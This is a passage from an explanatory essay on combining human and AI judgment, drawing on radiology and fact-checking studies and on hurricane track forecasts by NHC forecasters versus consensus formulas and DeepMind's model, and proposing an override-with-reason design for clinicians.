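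Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance at 50%, and the AI puts it at 30%. If the two estimates were independent, both would be evidence of disease, since both are above 10%, and together they would imply a 79% chance. But if both depend on the same faint shadow, the AI's lower figure is a reason to go below 50%, and a radiologist who treats the estimates as independent will mistakenly go above it.

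The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, given the mistakes people actually make. They assigned most cases to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI predictions. If the radiologists had combined the information correctly, far more cases would have gone to radiologists with AI predictions. A formula could combine the information instead, using the radiologist's own estimate as one input.

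### Dividing cases by confidence

A hospital can also use a rule to decide which cases need a person. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), the cases were statements that people had to classify as true or false. Suppose a well-calibrated AI gives a statement a probability *x* of being true. Following the AI is then right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The researchers measured *V*(*x*), how often people classify such statements correctly after seeing the AI's figure. A person should decide only if *V*(*x*) is higher than the AI's probability of being right, which means above 95% when the AI is 95% sure but only above 55% when it is 55% sure.

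People were much less accurate than the AI on statements where it was confident, so the best design automated those statements and left the uncertain ones to people. The researchers predicted the accuracy of five designs from the first stage of the experiment, then tested them, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. Once the confident cases were automated, showing people the AI's figure on the rest did not detectably improve accuracy.

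The two papers differ on why people give an AI too little weight. The radiologists appeared to undervalue the AI, while people checking facts weighted the AI about right but were overconfident in their own judgment. An accuracy figure for the AI would address only the undervaluing.

Two other studies let the AI's confidence decide whose answer to use. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. If confidence was 62% or lower, they used the majority answer of several people instead. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to eight datasets that included science questions, long texts and signs of deception. They used GPT-5-mini, a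 small model that others have since surpassed.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Combined by confidence | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| AI on cases where it was unsure | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People on those cases | 71.3% | 28.4% |

The last two rows largely explain the different results. Handing a case to a person helps only if the person is better than the AI on that case. When the fact-checker was unsure, people beat it by almost 11 points. GPT-5-mini's least confident cases were even harder for people than for the model. Across the second study, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items those were, no better than chance on the deception tasks.

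Even the larger gain of 1.6 points may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds on separate items, but their gain of 0.4 points was too small to distinguish from chance in their study.

Jain and colleagues also tried nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with its confidence or reasoning. They were more accurate when they saw only its search results and selected quotations, and this help raised the combined result to 91.3%. But after the group had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full display with verdict and confidence made people less accurate than working alone. A hospital that finds a display helpful for new clinicians should therefore test it again once they have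 experience.

Better AI can also make it unnecessary to divide the work between people and AI. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. They estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best design would still give people a substantial share of the statements but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

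With several systems, a hospital could use the joint record instead of one AI's stated confidence. For each pattern of answers from A, B and C, it could compare the harm from the formula's decisions with the harm from clinicians' decisions. In the record described earlier, the majority was right on only 49% of scans when B and C outvoted A, so those scans are obvious candidates for a human decision. The hospital would still have to check that its clinicians do better on them than the formula.

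### Hurricane forecasts and their yearly record

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) have a task much like the clinician's, but with better records. Every six hours, they consult many computer models and issue an official forecast of a storm's position and strength at eight times over the next five days. After the season, the center publishes the size of the errors in both the official forecasts and the models' forecasts.

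Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, define track error as the distance between a storm's forecast position and its actual position. They report the average error separately for each lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast looks. To allow for easy and hard seasons, they also compare each forecast with a simple baseline that uses only past storms and the current storm's motion:

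skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

A forecast that is no better than the baseline has a skill of 0%, and a perfect one has 100%.

Forecasters also see two kinds of combined forecast. A simple consensus averages several models equally. A corrected consensus weights its members by past performance and tries to remove their typical biases. The best-known corrected consensus is the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA). The table gives average track errors in nautical miles for 2025. Every row in a column covers the same forecasts, and the table includes only model results that forecasters could have had in time.

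| | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 71.6 | 230.9 | 403.7 |
| Simple consensus | 36.2 | 98.8 | 189.7 | 26.8 | 64.7 | 128.3 |
| HCCA | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 26.3 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
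| Google DeepMind's model | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 103 | 59 | 157 | 87 | 49 |

At five days in the Atlantic, the official forecast's skill was 100 × (428.8 − 168.5) / 428.8, or 61%.

In the Atlantic, HCCA's errors were 11% to 15% smaller than those of the simple consensus at every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, the two were nearly equal for the first two days, and HCCA was clearly better only after that. Unequal weights may not explain all of the difference, because the two formulas also combine different sets of models. Over the three Atlantic seasons from 2023 to 2025, the simple consensus was slightly better at the longer lead times, so the advantage of performance weights was not stable even with years of data.

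### Forecasters against the formulas

The forecasters did well against both formulas in 2025. In the Atlantic, the official forecast had smaller errors than the simple consensus at every lead time, and smaller errors than HCCA at every lead time except five days. In the eastern Pacific, it beat both at lead times of two days or more. Across the three Atlantic seasons, however, official forecasts and the best consensus forecasts had about the same skill.

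One possible reason for the better result in 2025 is that the center used AI models in its daily work for the first time that season. Google DeepMind's was the strongest. Its track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones up to four days ahead in the Atlantic, and from a day and a half onward in the eastern Pacific. The official Atlantic track forecasts were hard to beat, having set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024, according to *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025).

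The gap grew in 2026. Through September 6, DeepMind's track errors in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were smaller than those of the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). DeepMind's model also beat every other publicly available track forecast. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that it was still ahead of the official forecasts in mid-October. Three days before Hurricane Isaias hit Florida that month, the model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The leading physics-based systems placed landfall too far west and at least a day too late.

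Anyone who read the 2025 results and followed the naive rule of always using DeepMind's model in 2026 would have had smaller average track errors than the expert forecasters, at least until mid-October. Equal weighting also wastes such a large advantage. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists six members of the simple track consensus, including DeepMind's model, so the best source gets only a sixth of the weight when all six are available.

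The same rule would have worked less well for storm strength. DeepMind's model was the best single model for strength in the Atlantic in 2025, but through early September 2026 it was only about as accurate as the official forecast, and HCCA did best.

NHC forecasters receive short descriptions of how the models behave. Cangialosi's slide in *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do* lists global weather models as good for track but not for strength, regional hurricane models as good for strength but not for track, and AI models as good for both. The last description is too broad because it covers the European weather center's AI model as well as DeepMind's. WPLG Local 10 reports that the European AI model was worse at predicting strength in 2025 than a simple climate average. The model's developers introduced a partial correction in August 2026.

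### What the forecasters are trying to do

Part of the official forecast's deficit is deliberate. Emergency managers order evacuations based on these forecasts, and a predicted landfall that jumps back and forth every six hours is hard to act on. Forecasters therefore move the official track gradually and wait for evidence that a change in the models is real, knowing that this makes the track somewhat less accurate. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts four and five days ahead changed less from one issue to the next than either consensus did.

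Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, shows why average error can mislead. DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors for the storm, but its early forecasts jumped around. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Nobody has worked out how much of the 30% gap comes from forecasters' caution about changing the track and how much from giving the best model too little weight. A formula could also keep forecasts steady, for instance by averaging each new result with the previous forecast, so a preference for steadiness does not by itself require a human forecaster.

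Forecasters have a stronger record on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots (35 miles per hour) in 24 hours. The center scores these forecasts by dividing correct warnings by the sum of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts scored higher than the models in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. This advantage is valuable because a storm that strengthens just before landfall leaves people little time to escape. But DeepMind's model entered operations only in 2025, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether forecasters can still add as much to its forecasts.

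### Why hurricanes are a favorable case

Few overseers will have a record this good. Forecasters get a new test every six hours and learn within five days whether they were right. Experts can measure a storm's position, although they settle the exact track only after the season. All the models predict the same thing about the same storm. The forecast also doesn't affect where the storm goes or whether forecasters find out, whereas a clinician may never discover a bleed on a scan she chose not to send for review.

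Even so, the record is smaller than it looks, because the 59 five-day Atlantic forecasts in the table came from a handful of storms, and consecutive forecasts for one storm tend to share errors. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only ten named Atlantic storms in 2026, one of which became a hurricane. The large lead of DeepMind's model is convincing because it has appeared in two seasons and more than one ocean, but a difference of a few miles in one season would not be.

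The clinician's task is harder in most of these respects. If expert forecasters with quick, public feedback only match the best formulas over three years, an ordinary overseer who has a short record to work from and learns outcomes late will probably do worse than a well-built formula on routine cases.

### Where a person can beat the formula

A person's best advantage is information that the advisors lack. The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, and the AI did not have it because hospitals find such data hard to share for training. This advantage shrinks whenever developers give an AI more of the patient's record, and it disappears if the clinician has only the image that A, B and C have already read.

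People can also respond to a change before the record reflects it. If B's vendor replaces the underlying model, a formula will keep using the old weights until someone resets them. A new advisor raises the same problem. HCCA needs past performance to set its weights, and the center's list of HCCA members did not include DeepMind's model even after that model's success in 2025. Forecasters could use the model immediately, but they still had to judge how far to trust it. By 2026 they were trusting it less than its results justified, or at least following it less closely.

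*Beyond AI advice* points out that the law can hold a human expert accountable in a way that it can't hold an algorithm. This is a good reason to name a responsible person, but it doesn't show that this person should reweigh the advice on every scan. A hospital could make a senior clinician answerable for the formula, including its weights, its tests and the decision to switch it off.

The formula gives the same answer to the same inputs at the end of a night shift as at the start. It also avoids both of the radiologists' mistakes, if its designers have measured the overlap between advisors correctly. Because it applies the same method to every case, the hospital can run it on last year's scans to find out exactly how it would have performed, which is impossible for a clinician's judgment. But if the record is short or the labels are wrong, the formula will repeat the same error on every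 scan until someone corrects it.

### Departing from the rule for a stated reason

A middle design shows the clinician the formula's answer and lets her depart from it only if she gives a reason. This makes the formula's answer the default, which stands unless she has information the formula doesn't include. With ordinary advice, her own first impression usually stands. In the ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI rejected about two thirds of its good advice.

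If she records her own reading before she sees the formula's answer, the hospital keeps an independent judgment that it can later score or add to the formula as a fourth vote. The screen could then show the result and the votes behind it, such as "Review: A yes, B no, C no." To override the result, she would choose a reason from a short list, such as that she has clinical information the systems lack, that the image is poor, or that one system has recently changed.

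The hospital should require a stronger reason to cancel a review than to add one, because missing an urgent scan does far more harm than a needless review. Adding a review might take only a click, while a request to cancel one could go to another clinician who reads the scan without seeing either answer, as in the tie-breaker method.

A log of departures shows whether they help. Suppose the clinician departs from the formula on 50 of 1,000 scans and is right on 32. She has corrected 32 of the formula's errors and added 18, which raises accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. But with only 50 departures, her true success rate could plausibly be from 49% to 77%, so she may be doing no better than chance. Pooling several clinicians' departures would give an answer sooner, and sorting them by reason would be even more useful. If departures based on clinical history are right 80% of the time and those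 based on a second look at the image only 40%, the hospital could keep the first reason on the list and drop the second.

No experiment with several AI advisors has tested this design, and it could fail in two ways. Busy clinicians might pick the first reason on the list without thinking and overrule the formula as often as before. Or the extra step might discourage them from overruling it even when they have good grounds, especially if managers hold each override against them. A trial should therefore count both the formula's errors that clinicians accepted and the correct answers they overturned, and compare the total harm with the harm the formula would have caused alone.
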